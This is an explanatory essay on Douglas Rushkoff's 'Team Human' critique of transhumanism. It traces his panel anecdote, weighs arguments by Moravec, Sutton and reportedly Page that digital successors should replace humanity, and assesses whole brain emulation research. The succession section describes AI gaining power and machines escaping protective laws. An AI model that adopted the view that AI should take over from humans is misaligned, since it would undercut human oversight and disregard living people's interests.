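# Douglas Rushkoff's critique of transhumanism, the singularity and mind uploading

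## Rushkoff's panel exchange and the ideas it concerned

Douglas Rushkoff, an American media theorist and professor at Queens College in the City University of New York, argues against the idea that human beings should merge with machines, move their minds into them or make way for them. He calls his side of this dispute "Team Human", which is also the title of the podcast he started in 2016 and a book he published in 2019. He usually explains the name with a story about a panel discussion where he defended humanity's place in the future, and a transhumanist on the same stage answered that Rushkoff was only saying so because he was human.

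### An enthusiast turned critic

According to CalArts' *I'm Douglas Rushkoff and I'm with Team Human* (2019), a profile by his old art school, Rushkoff took a master's degree in theatre in 1986. He came to computing through the psychedelic counterculture. In *Team Human*, an interview with the magazine Space Cadet, Rushkoff (2019) recalled that college friends, Grateful Dead fans who weren't really computer people, moved to Silicon Valley and became some of the first software developers. His book *Cyberia* described that world of raves, role-playing games and the early internet. Its first publisher cancelled it in 1993 because, as he remembers it, the publisher thought the internet would be over by the time the book came out. Another publisher released it in 1994, according to CJR's *Douglas Rushkoff on Being the Intellectual Dominatrix of Billionaire Tech Bros* (2025).

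In those years Rushkoff wanted technology to develop at its own pace. The literary agent John Brockman reports in *Douglas Rushkoff* that Rushkoff told him he had seen everyone who wanted to slow it down as an enemy of evolution, likely to keep humanity from "the next level of complexity". The people he later argued with similarly described history as a climb towards complexity.

In *Human After All*, a profile in the magazine Good Trouble, Rushkoff (2020) dates his first worries to around 1993, when *Wired* began to present the internet as a new field for corporate growth. He calls his 1999 book *Coercion*, about the tricks of salesmen and marketers, the bigger turning point. In *A Conversation with Douglas Rushkoff, Digital Media Expert, Graphic Novelist and Documentarian* (Rushkoff and Traub, 2014), he said he had expected anyone who used digital media to come to see money, politics and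 religion as things people had made and could rewrite. He was later disappointed to see young people take Facebook at face value.

His 2022 book *Survival of the Richest* is about billionaires who plan to escape the catastrophes they expect. In the essay behind it, Rushkoff objected to the wish to transcend the body, vulnerability and dependence on other people, but found nothing wrong with "madly optimistic appraisals" of what technology might do for society. He also rejects the label of pessimist. In *We Still Haven't Reached the Best Part of the Trip*, Rushkoff (2022) counts himself among the first to have celebrated digital culture.

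### Transhumanism, the singularity and mind uploading

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. The philosopher Max More, who founded the modern movement, wrote in 1990 of continuing and accelerating the "evolution of intelligent life beyond its currently human form and human limitations". The transhumanist David Wood quotes More in *Humans*, a reply to Rushkoff (Wood 2018), and says more plainly that humanity can and should use technology to get past the damaging limits of human nature. His examples include online courses, meditation, "smart drugs", genetic changes and software that gives advice as a good friend would.

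Wood describes a programme for improving people. More's wording is broader, since intelligent life beyond its present human form could be an altered human being or an artificial mind that was never human. The quarrel in Rushkoff's story is about what he calls digital successors, artificial minds that take humanity's place. A person can be a transhumanist in Wood's sense without wanting them to take over.

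The American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil, the best-known exponent of the singularity, uses the word to mean a coming period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life, which he dates to about 2045. Rushkoff and many of his listeners use it in a simpler sense. Shareable's *Recap*, a report on one of Rushkoff's talks, defines it as roughly the point at which technology is expected to overtake humans. Both definitions describe an expected event. The transhumanist on the panel also had a view about what people ought to do when it arrives.

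Mind uploading means transferring or copying a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Its advocates usually propose doing this through whole brain emulation, which involves scanning a brain in enough detail that a computer model of it behaves as the original would. Martine Rothblatt, a technology executive who writes about the ethics of such software, uses the related term "mind clone". In Virtual Futures' *Virtually Human*, the transcript of a 2015 panel discussion, Rothblatt defines a mind clone as software that one or more people judge to be identical in its core consciousness to a particular human being. This definition depends on observers' judgment and does not specify how the software is made.

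### The exchange

Rushkoff gives the fullest account in an undated video for the website Big Think. He says he was on a panel with "a famous transhumanist", who argued that humans must accept that they will have to "pass the torch of evolution to our digital successors". In his account, the transhumanist said that once computers were really thinking, and thinking better than people, humans should stay around only as long as the machines needed them to keep the lights on and oil the circuits, and then fade into oblivion.

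Rushkoff objected that human beings are still special. He said that people are weird and quirky, that they have David Lynch movies, odd yoga positions and things they don't understand, and that they deserve a place in the digital future. The transhumanist replied, "Oh, Rushkoff, you're just saying that because you're human."

The choice of Lynch, a director known for baffling films, fits a point Rushkoff made in a talk at Techonomy, a business and technology conference. He said that a person can watch a Lynch film and take pleasure in not understanding what it means. He holds that computers, which work in ones and zeros, treat this ambiguity as noise, while he considers it the human part.

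His opponent did not dispute any of this, but said that a human would naturally rate human quirks highly. Rushkoff took the remark as an accusation of hubris, as though he were merely defending his "little team", and decided to accept that he was a human and on Team Human. He adds in the video that people "who want to get rid of the humans" are the team's opponents, and the algorithms are not.

### How the story developed

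The earliest dated version predates the podcast. On 11 August 2015 Rushkoff moderated a discussion about artificial intelligence and mind clones at IBM Watson in New York, organised by Virtual Futures. He described a "West Coast singularity trend" whose adherents see the history of the cosmos as information striving for complexity, first through atoms and molecules, then through cells, organisms and civilisations, and now through machines. In their view, he said, humans matter only insofar as they keep the machine going. According to Virtual Futures' transcript, he said that when he protests that humans matter, "they say, 'Oh, you only say that because you're a human.'"

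So Rushkoff was already using the line by then, including the part about hubris. But he was reporting it, and nobody on the IBM panel said it to him. When he asked Rothblatt for an opinion, Rothblatt sided with him and called the outlook hubristic. The IBM panel therefore cannot be the one in the story. If there was a single famous exchange, it either took place earlier or came later and repeated something Rushkoff had already heard from others. In the 2015 version, he attributes the line to a plural "they" and mentions no stage or particular opponent. The phrase "Team Human" does not come up in the discussion either, although Rushkoff released an edited recording of it on his podcast two years later.

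The name "Team Human" appears thirteen months after the IBM event in Rushkoff (2016), *Team Human*, the podcast's announcement, dated 5 September. The announcement begins with the thousands of emails he had received since his book *Throwing Rocks at the Google Bus*, from people, companies and towns that wanted to spread prosperity more widely. He uses the name for those who want to stop optimising human lives for economic growth. He then turns to the scientists and chief executives who, he writes, regard humanity as a temporary stage in information's journey towards complexity. In their view, humans "should pass the torch", and any wish to stay on as more than a memory card is hubris. The announcement contains every part of the transhumanist's argument, in the same vocabulary, but does not mention the panel or Rushkoff's retort.

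Two years later, Rushkoff explained the project without the anecdote. In *Douglas Rushkoff*, an interview published in 2018 by the British innovation foundation Nesta, he describes Team Human as an argument for "a role for human beings in the future". He considers technologies pro-human if they connect people to one another and anti-human if they isolate them.

The earliest dated telling known to include both the name and the retort is Rushkoff's TED talk, *How to be "Team Human" in the digital future*. TheTVDB's *Douglas Rushkoff* (2018), an entry in a television database, gives the talk's release date as 13 December 2018, more than three years after the evening at IBM. Rushkoff now speaks of a single man, "a transhumanist", on a single panel. He also adds to the man's position the idea that people might, at best, upload their consciousness to a silicon chip before accepting their extinction.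 Rushkoff's answer is a little more philosophical than in the Big Think video. He says that human beings can embrace ambiguity, that they understand paradox and that they are conscious.

Rushkoff told further variants of the story on his book tour. In Palo Alto, the writer from Shareable heard him describe his opponent as a "technologist" who believed in the singularity and thought it both inevitable and an evolutionary advance. Rushkoff said the panel had taken place "some years back", which is consistent with a date before August 2015. This version adds a punchline to his reply: "guilty as charged, I'm on team human."

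At Civic Hall in New York he was more guarded. He told the audience that one Silicon Valley leader's ideas had made him want to fight back, but refused to say whose. The reporter wrote in MediaPost's *Douglas Rushkoff* that he was "presumably talking about Ray Kurzweil". This was a guess about whose ideas had provoked Rushkoff, and the article does not mention a panel.

Rushkoff himself names Kurzweil in the Techonomy talk, which probably also dates from 2019, since he refers to Uber's troubles on the stock market. "When I make that argument to a singularity person like Kurzweil," Rushkoff says, he is told that he is only saying it because he is human. A few minutes earlier, he had attributed a blunter statement to Kurzweil without giving a source: "The future for humanity is extinction. The future of information is digital."

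Seven years later, Rushkoff (2026) still names Kurzweil but leaves out the retort. In *The Internet Felt Like This in 1994*, an essay of 27 April about his first real project with an AI system, he introduces himself as "the original spokesperson for Team Human against transhumanists like Ray Kurzweil", who had argued for passing the evolutionary torch to "our robot successors".

### Who said it

Rushkoff's recorded remarks show that he was repeating the retort by August 2015 and linking it to the name Team Human by December 2018. He is the only source for what happened on the panel. He does not give the date, the occasion or the opponent's name in any of these tellings, and no other participant or audience member is known to have confirmed the exchange.

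It is plausible, because he had been talking to people interested in the singularity for years. In October 2010, Danaylov (2010), in *Douglas Rushkoff*, introduced him as a guest on a podcast about the subject. In the 2015 discussion he also began by saying that people "seem to be arguing" this view, then corrected himself to say that they actually were, "at me". He sounds as if he is complaining about a conversation he had had more than once.

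It is unclear whether the panel was a single event. In the Big Think video and the TED talk, Rushkoff says a man made the remark to him on a panel. In 2015 and at Techonomy, he says he hears it whenever he makes the argument to people of a certain kind. He may have heard the remark often and remembered one occasion in particular, or he may have combined several arguments into one scene, as practised speakers do.

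The same caution applies to the name "Team Human". The 2016 podcast announcement does not mention the panel, but it was short, so the omission is weak evidence that the name did not originate there. Still, Rushkoff's explanation at the time concerned economics as much as digital successors, and the link to the retort is a later recollection.

There is little evidence that the retort was Kurzweil's. He is famous, and Rushkoff has twice offered him as an example of the type. But "a singularity person like Kurzweil" could mean Kurzweil or somebody who resembles him, and the 2026 essay connects him with the torch, not with the retort. At the IBM event, shortly after reporting the retort, Rushkoff named Kurzweil in a joke about the singularity as the moment after which "Ray Kurzweil's dad talks to us", but he did not attribute the retort to him. Kurzweil writes of humans merging with their machines,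 which is different from asking humans to fade into oblivion. On this evidence, the retort is best attributed to an unnamed transhumanist, as reported by Rushkoff.

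## Should humans give way to digital successors?

The transhumanist in Rushkoff's story is unnamed, but other people have defended much the same position under their own names. This succession view holds that it would be acceptable, or even good, for digital successors to replace humans. Its defenders give reasons that Rushkoff's short retelling leaves out, and one of them expected people to have a much more pleasant life than the circuit-oiling in Rushkoff's story.

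### The case for succession

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the classic case in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He argues that humans inherit both genes and culture, and that they store more and more of their culture outside their bodies, in libraries and computers. Culture still needs biological people to keep it going. But once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, he expects culture to pass from one generation of machines to the next. Human DNA will then "find itself out of a job", and humanity will lose its place to its "own artificial progeny".

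Moravec did not think this was bad news. He wrote that what awaits is "not oblivion", because he saw the robots as humanity's "progeny". In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, included in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said that robots would be a continuation of humanity and would no more mean its extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before them. In *The Universal Robot* he wrote that humanity will have either produced "a worthy successor" or turned itself into something new, depending on one's point of view.

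The comparison with children is weaker than it looks. Parents die whether or not they have children, and humanity survives through the children because they are human. Whether humanity could survive through robots is the point in dispute.

In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec expected robots to take over nearly all paid work, while human voters taxed the automated companies and paid themselves the proceeds as a pension. He called this "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". Robots would have no vote, and the companies' software would contain laws protecting people. Anyone could choose to become a machine, but would have to renounce legal standing as a human and leave Earth, with a severance payment large enough for a homestead in space.

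In Rushkoff's story, humans stay only as long as the computers need them. Moravec's arrangement is nearly the reverse, because his machines work for the humans. In space, however, former humans and abandoned companies, which he calls "Exes", would redesign themselves free of the protective laws. He expected Exes to swallow neighbours that fell behind. He allowed that the law-abiding companies might have to defend Earth from what went on in space, in which case the humans' retirement would last only as long as that defence did.

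Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, has become the best-known living defender of succession. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. He said that no government or organisation can decide for humanity how the world should run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time.

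The last step is plausible, since humans dominate other animals largely through intelligence, but it is less certain than Sutton suggests. The most intelligent people do not usually run countries. AI development is hard to stop without a world government, but states have still agreed to ban other technologies. Because the conclusion covers augmented humans as well as AI, a person could accept all four steps and still expect people to be in charge.

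Sutton welcomes the change for separate reasons. He asks people to step aside from being human and take "the point of view of the universe". From there, he sees that dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed minds. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers can understand and improve what they make. He thinks people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring, and he warns against the "entitlement" of those who got here first. He also thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change. In his talk *The future of AI* on 10 February 2026, Sutton (2026) recommended embracing AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

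Patel accepted the four steps but was not reassured. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that kinship with a future generation would be no reason to hand it power if it held Nazi values. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good and added that change should be voluntary. But if succession is voluntary, people can refuse it, so it isn't inevitable. Sutton could answer that people may hand over power in many small, voluntary steps and arrive at a result that nobody chose. That seems realistic, but agreeing to each step is a poor form of consent to the result.

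Sutton's better moral argument is that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves, as the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports. Moravec had expected "few qualms" about keeping thinking machines in bondage, because their makers could build them to enjoy it. If digital minds have interests of their own, Sutton is surely right that their permanent subordination needs a justification. But a duty to treat them fairly would require much less of humans than a duty to give way to them.

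Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, holds a blunter version of the view, according to Elon Musk. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk testified on 28 April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk told the court that when he worried aloud about AI in 2015, Page called him a "specieist", a term modelled on "racist" for someone biased in favour of their own species. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived.

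Like the account of Rushkoff's panel, the account of this exchange relies on one man's memory of a conversation in which the other man looks bad. Musk also had a reason to tell the story, since it explains why he helped to found OpenAI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes it as "oft-told".

Musk has moved towards the other side. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* reports that in August 2014 he tweeted that he hoped humans were not just a "biological boot loader", the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that by October 2026 he was saying this role could count as success if superintelligence spread beyond Earth, though he still warned about the risks of AI.

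### Kurzweil's merger

Ray Kurzweil, whom Rushkoff most often names as his opponent, describes people merging with their technology and does not hold the succession view in this form. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he says this merger will lead to a world that is "still human" but no longer bound to biology. He thinks humans are human because they try to go beyond their limits. The merger also appears in the subtitle of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), *When We Merge with AI*.

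He explained the mechanism at a Techonomy conference shortly after the 2016 US election, in a discussion Worth published as *The Evolution Revolution*. He predicted that in the 2030s, devices the size of blood cells would enter the brain and connect the neocortex, its outer layer, to computers in the cloud. He describes the neocortex as a hierarchy of about 300 million modules that recognise patterns, with simple features such as straight lines at the bottom and judgments such as "that's funny" at the top. The cloud would add more modules at the top. Two million years ago, larger foreheads gave human ancestors extra neocortex, which in his account made language and art possible, but heads could not keep growing without making birth impossible. An extension in the cloud would have no such limit. He expected people to become "funnier and more musical".

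This is hard to reconcile with "The future for humanity is extinction", a line Rushkoff attributed to Kurzweil at a later Techonomy event. Kurzweil's books argue the opposite, and the line is unsourced, so it should not be treated as a quotation.

Rushkoff's claim is more defensible as an interpretation. Kurzweil expects human intelligence to multiply a billionfold by 2045, with nearly all the growth in the non-biological part. On those figures, the biological brain would contribute roughly a billionth of a person's thinking. Someone who believes that being human depends on having a mortal body and being physically present with others could reasonably call that the end of humanity, even if nobody died. Kurzweil can deny this because his definition of humanity lets people change almost without limit. But he expects people to still be there afterwards, enjoying more of the humour and music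 that Rushkoff wants to protect, while the transhumanist on the panel expected them to fade away.

### "Because you're human" as an argument

The retort is that Rushkoff believes humans deserve a place in the future because he is human and loyal to his own kind. On this view, a belief that comes from group loyalty carries no weight, so everyone else may ignore it.

The objection that Rushkoff sides with humans because he is human does not refute the reasons he had given, good or bad. Even where loyalty is the whole cause of a belief, pointing this out only removes one ground for trusting it. A mother who thinks her son is innocent may be biased, and he may still be innocent. The transhumanist therefore needs a further argument, about the worth of humanity's successors, to conclude that humans should step aside.

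That argument runs into the same objection. The transhumanist is human too, and he prizes intelligence and complexity, which humans value and which people on technology panels tend to have built their careers on. He can fairly reply that he is arguing against his own side, and that people generally trust those who speak against their own interest. But this answers only the charge of bias toward humans. Those who build the successors, or hope to join them, have plenty to gain from believing that the change is good, including the pride Sutton recommends. If having a human source discredits a value, it discredits the preference for complexity as well as the preference for humans, which leaves no reason to favor succession.

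In an onstage discussion with Kurzweil that Worth published, the design theorist Benjamin Bratton raised a related but more sensible worry. He argued that people tend to recognise intelligence in machines only when it resembles their idea of human thought. This is a good reason to look at machines more carefully, but not a reason to think less of people.

The philosopher Bernard Williams went further and defended the bias itself. In "The Human Prejudice", an essay published posthumously in 2006, he argued that human activities can have significance only from a human point of view, and that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans could matter or not matter. If he is right, Sutton's appeal to the universe fails, because the universe has no point of view from which designed minds could be preferable to evolved ones. Williams also denied that siding with humans is like racism. He thought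 racists usually back up their preference with false claims about the people they despise, whereas "he's a human being" can serve as a reason without any such claims. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. When somebody proposes to help them, he wrote, the only question left is "Which side are you on?" Rushkoff's "guilty as charged" gives the same answer more informally.

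Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who popularized the word "speciesism", replied in *Speciesism and Moral Status* (2009) that people ask that question in wars and ethnic conflicts to demand solidarity and make doubt look like treason. In his view, the ability to suffer matters but species membership does not, and similar interests deserve equal consideration whoever has them.

Williams is more convincing about where values come from, but Singer is right that loyalty alone can be used to excuse almost anything. Their disagreement matters less for succession than it might seem, because equal consideration would count the interests of both digital minds, if they have any, and some eight billion people, most of whom want to go on living. Page's reported answer ignores those people's interests, so it fails the anti-speciesist's own test. A utilitarian who adds up happiness could still favour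 replacement if the successors were numerous and happy enough. This is the strongest impartial case for succession, but it holds only if digital minds have experiences.

A smaller version of the dispute reached American politics in October 2026. Anthropic had forbidden customers to be repeatedly cruel to its Claude AI models. Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans*, reports that Musk wrote that cruelty to something that "believes it is experiencing pain" was not acceptable. According to Common Dreams' *'Humans First'* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders answered that people should worry about the pain AI could cause humanity, "not the other way around". But nobody has to choose between these concerns, because a rule against cruelty to machines takes nothing from humans and falls far short of letting machines replace them.

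### Rushkoff's reasons for human worth

If the retort fails, Rushkoff's reasons have to be convincing on their own. He has given at least four, usually mixed together, and they vary a good deal in quality.

Rushkoff's favourite argument for human worth is that humans can live with ambiguity and paradox, while computers deal in ones and zeros. This confuses how a machine stores information with what the information can represent. A program running on binary hardware can assign probabilities to several readings of a film and keep them all open, and a language model can discuss why a paradox has no tidy solution. Neurons also either fire or don't. Rushkoff's better point is that people take pleasure in not understanding a David Lynch film, which raises the question of whether a machine could feel pleasure at all. Even if none can, this is a risky basis for human worth, because a machine might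 one day meet the same standard and babies would do poorly by it.

Rushkoff also appeals to human ignorance. In the Big Think video, he remarks that scientists can't fully explain what goes on in a square centimetre of soil, then says, "Until we understand what it is we are, we shouldn't get rid of us." This is a sound rule for any irreversible step. It works against Sutton in particular, who thinks designers will understand the minds they make, while Patel worried about giving power to "entities we don't fully understand". But the word "until" means that the rule supports a delay, which would end once we had a complete science of human beings. The rule also applies to digital minds, which people should presumably not destroy before they understand them.

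The idea that people have worth they need not earn is stronger. Rushkoff puts it most clearly in *Summer of Ludd and the New Presentist Activism*, an essay of 30 July 2026, where he asks whether people can see one another as "faces, not functions". He draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that morality begins when one person looks into another's face. If this is right, a list of human talents was the wrong answer to the transhumanist, because the panel's proposal was wrong to make people's survival depend on their usefulness. An obvious difficulty is that a digital mind might claim unearned worth too. Rushkoff can accept that claim, because he asks for a place for humans in the digital future, and humans could share that future with digital minds.

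Rushkoff's remaining argument is that the wish to transcend humanity excuses treating some people as less than human. In the video he connects this wish with slavery, toxic waste and the children sent into caves to dig up metals for phones. The historical connection is doubtful, since slavery is much older than transhumanism and greed explains the mines well enough, as his own criticism of economic growth would suggest. The transhumanism of David Wood, who wants to free people from damaging limits, also doesn't require contempt for anyone.

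In the July essay, Rushkoff found a more careful version of this argument in Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, a formal letter of church teaching. The Pope warns that people who see the human being as "something to be perfected or surpassed" will more readily write off some lives as worth less than others. This applies to supporters of the succession view who rank beings by intelligence, because anyone who says a cleverer machine should displace a human has to explain why a cleverer human should not displace a less clever one. The warning has less force against people who want to cure ageing. Rushkoff also approves of the Pope's warning that eliminating all suffering would extinguish love and desire, but few transhumanists need to defend eliminating all suffering.

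### Living people and future beings

The July essay mainly criticizes longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Its best-known advocate is the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Rushkoff was invited to debate MacAskill but could not justify the time and travel, so he wrote down his thoughts instead.

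Rushkoff accuses technology executives of using these ideas to put trillions of "post-human life forms" ahead of the people alive now. He compares them with Jean-Paul Sartre and other French leftists, who defended Soviet labour camps for the sake of a better future society, and sides with Albert Camus, who broke with Sartre in 1952. He asks whether a child should die of thirst today because the data centre that uses her drinking water might save ten children tomorrow. He adds that people who call the outcome inevitable have found a way to avoid responsibility for it. That objection could be raised against Sutton's four steps, although Sutton does say people should try to make the future good.

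MacAskill's answer, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), starts from premises that are hard to reject: future people count, there may be a great many of them, and people today can affect their lives. He also writes that calculations which justify a harmful act by its good consequences are almost never right in practice. So Rushkoff overstates his case when he says that longtermism has "no limiting principle", though he admits that MacAskill is less simplistic than his followers. Rushkoff is also wrong to say that effective altruists have never encountered Derek Parfit, since MacAskill's book builds on Parfit's work about future people. But he can fairly ask whether the limits hold when the imagined benefits are enormous. They did not restrain Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's best-known donors, who committed a multibillion-dollar fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

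Rushkoff's own alternative has trouble accounting for future generations. He writes that "all we actually have is the now" and that the future is imaginary, yet he objects to environmental damage, much of which will fall on people not yet born. When he attacked longtermism on the Resilience podcast *Tech Bros on Acid with Douglas Rushkoff* (2022), his sympathetic host, Asher Miller, pointed out that concern for future generations was sensible and that climate policy needed more of it. Rushkoff agreed but said that people owed those generations a knowledge of history, not a fresh start. In 2026 he suggests that treating people well today may also produce the best long-term results, but he acknowledges that this is "what-iffing" and offers no evidence for it.

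Rushkoff also redefines Team Human in the essay. "Team Human is actual humans, not an idea," he writes, and there is "no humanity in the abstract". He says Musk means something else by being on Team Human. The new definition suits Rushkoff's complaints about lost jobs and drained water, because those harms affect people who exist. It is less useful for objecting to a gentle succession. In the comfortable retirement Moravec describes, everyone now alive could live a long and well-funded life while machines slowly took over, and no actual human would have been sacrificed. Rushkoff could object to that only by appealing to humanity in the abstract, which his new definition rules out.

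## Can a mind be uploaded, and would the person survive?

Uploading would blur the line between people and their digital successors, because some of the successors would remember having been human. Rushkoff doubts uploading can work and thinks people shouldn't want it. He tends to raise both objections at once, but they need different answers.

### How whole brain emulation would work

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written after a 2007 workshop in Oxford, set out the plan that later researchers have mostly started from. The first step is to preserve the brain, usually by fixing its tissue with chemicals. This stops all brain activity, so the plan can work only if the brain stores memories in its physical structure.

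There is good evidence that memory can survive a halt in brain activity. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. According to *Structural brain preservation*, this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality. Trained worms have also kept their learned behaviour after being stored at very low temperatures and revived, according to *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*. However, a researcher who ran the worm experiment also co-wrote that paper, and nobody has independently repeated the experiment.

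Next, a machine cuts the brain into very thin slices and an electron microscope photographs them. The workshop's participants thought the images would need to show details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. Software then traces each neuron through the stack of images, finds the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals) and estimates how each one behaves. This produces a database of the brain's parts and connections. Researchers add rules for how each part changes over time, and a computer runs the model. The model would also need a simulated or robotic body, because people deprived of sensation or movement show mental deficits within days.

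Slicing destroys the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom looked for non-destructive methods but thought these had poor prospects. An MRI scanner, for example, cannot resolve anything much smaller than 8 micrometres in living tissue, which is more than a hundred times too coarse for uploading.

The main alternative is gradual replacement, which Kurzweil discusses in *The Singularity Is Near* and Sandberg and Bostrom credit to Moravec. Tiny machines would replace the brain piece by piece with artificial parts that do the same work, while the rest of the brain kept functioning. This may sound less frightening, but it is technically harder because every new part would have to work with the living tissue around it. Kurzweil's merger with the cloud would leave the biological brain in place, and Sandberg and Bostrom do not count that kind of extension as emulation.

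### Copying a brain without understanding it

In his Big Think video, Rushkoff says only computer engineers think they know what consciousness is, while neuroscientists say they are "nowhere close". He finds it shocking that people who can't explain a square centimetre of soil expect to upload themselves.

Sandberg and Bostrom answer that nobody has to understand a brain to copy it. They think researchers need to know what the parts are and how each responds to its neighbours. If researchers model these correctly, the larger patterns should appear by themselves, including any that produce consciousness, even if nobody ever finds out how they do so.

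Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulating a brain requires enough understanding to recognise which data matter. This gives Rushkoff's comparison with soil some force, because a scientist who doesn't know what keeps soil alive won't know what to put in an artificial version.

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists about how the brain stores memories for *What are memories made of?* The survey ran from August to October 2024 and included 33 specialists in the physical basis of memory and 279 contributors to a computational neuroscience conference. About 70% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of the connections between neurons. There was no consensus on which features of the brain a scientist would have to measure to recover a memory. 46% agreed and 32% disagreed that a static snapshot of a whole brain,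 including its molecules, would be enough in principle to read out one specific memory.

The median survey respondent saw a 40% chance that somebody could in theory use a well-preserved brain to build an emulation that reproduced the original's long-term memory behaviour. The median estimate rose to 62% if scientists had also recorded the activity of that animal's brain cells while it was alive. The median for the easier task of decoding at least some memories was 41%, but few respondents may have held that view, because the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The median dates by which respondents saw an even chance of a first emulation were 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

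These are opinions from a small and perhaps unusual group. Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the others replied, and one author works at a foundation devoted to biostasis, the preservation of people for possible revival. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for uploading had no special reason to answer. The dates may also be too late, because researchers rely on AI to trace neurons and AI has improved a lot since 2024.

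The survey did not ask about consciousness, so it can't show who claims to understand it. But it does show that many neuroscientists think a working copy of a brain is possible, so computer engineers are not the only people who take uploading seriously. Rushkoff is probably still right that scientists are "nowhere close" to understanding consciousness, since they disagree even about how a mouse's brain stores the route through a maze.

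### What a copy might miss

Rushkoff also objects that every simulation misses something. He compares listening to a great CD with being in a jazz club, and says people understand only some of the differences.

Supporters of emulation agree that simulations miss things, so they distinguish simulation from emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a system whose current state and inputs determine its next state, and whose current state determines its output. A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if its internal states also correspond one to one with the first's and change by the same rule. Sandberg and Bostrom relax this requirement for brains, which are noisy and probably chaotic. An emulated brain need only behave as the original might have with slightly different noise.

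The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference between imitating a person and emulating one with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if a friend asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. A CD is even further from an emulation, because it can only replay one performance.

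Rushkoff could reply, correctly, that an emulation would leave things out too. Supporters of emulation hope that there is a level of detail below which omissions don't matter, a condition Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A computer chip has this property, because small variations in current make no difference as long as the ones and zeros come out right. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, small movements alter the large ones. Most of the Oxford workshop's participants guessed that a brain model would have to include at least the firing of individual neurons and perhaps the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no such level.

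Nobody has found that level, even for a fly. In early March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and ate. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, reports that Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fly. The foundation disputed the claim and called for agreed standards of success.

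Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more modest. The team used a model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, based on a connectome, or wiring map, of a real fly's brain. When the virtual fly touches sugar, the software activates the matching taste neurons and calculates how the rest of the brain responds. It then sets the body's speed and direction from a handful of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain; a real fly has over a thousand of these. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The cycle repeats every 15 milliseconds. The team acknowledges that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and that what the fly sees has little effect on what it does.

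The walking in the video is therefore poor evidence that the simulated brain is a faithful copy. Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues made this point by connecting the same kind of virtual fly body to the simulated wiring of a nematode worm. According to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, they trained this hybrid by trial and error until it walked too. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told the magazine that it was fair to say Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy".

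Shiu's earlier work is more impressive than the video. Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in their 2024 model identical properties and set the strength of all the connections with a single adjustable number. The model still predicted which circuits flies use for feeding and grooming, so a good deal of a fly's behaviour must depend on its wiring. But fly brains are much alike from one animal to the next, and the mammalian cortex depends far more on learning, so reproducing an instinct that all flies share is still some way from reproducing one person's memories.

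A newer map prompted more demonstrations in September 2026. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented the wiring of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that software engineers soon had it running the video game *Doom*. Mineault, who writes that "we have not uploaded flies," looked into a similar demonstration with the rhythm game *Beat Saber* and found that its maker had trained it heavily on one song and that it barely used its visual input.

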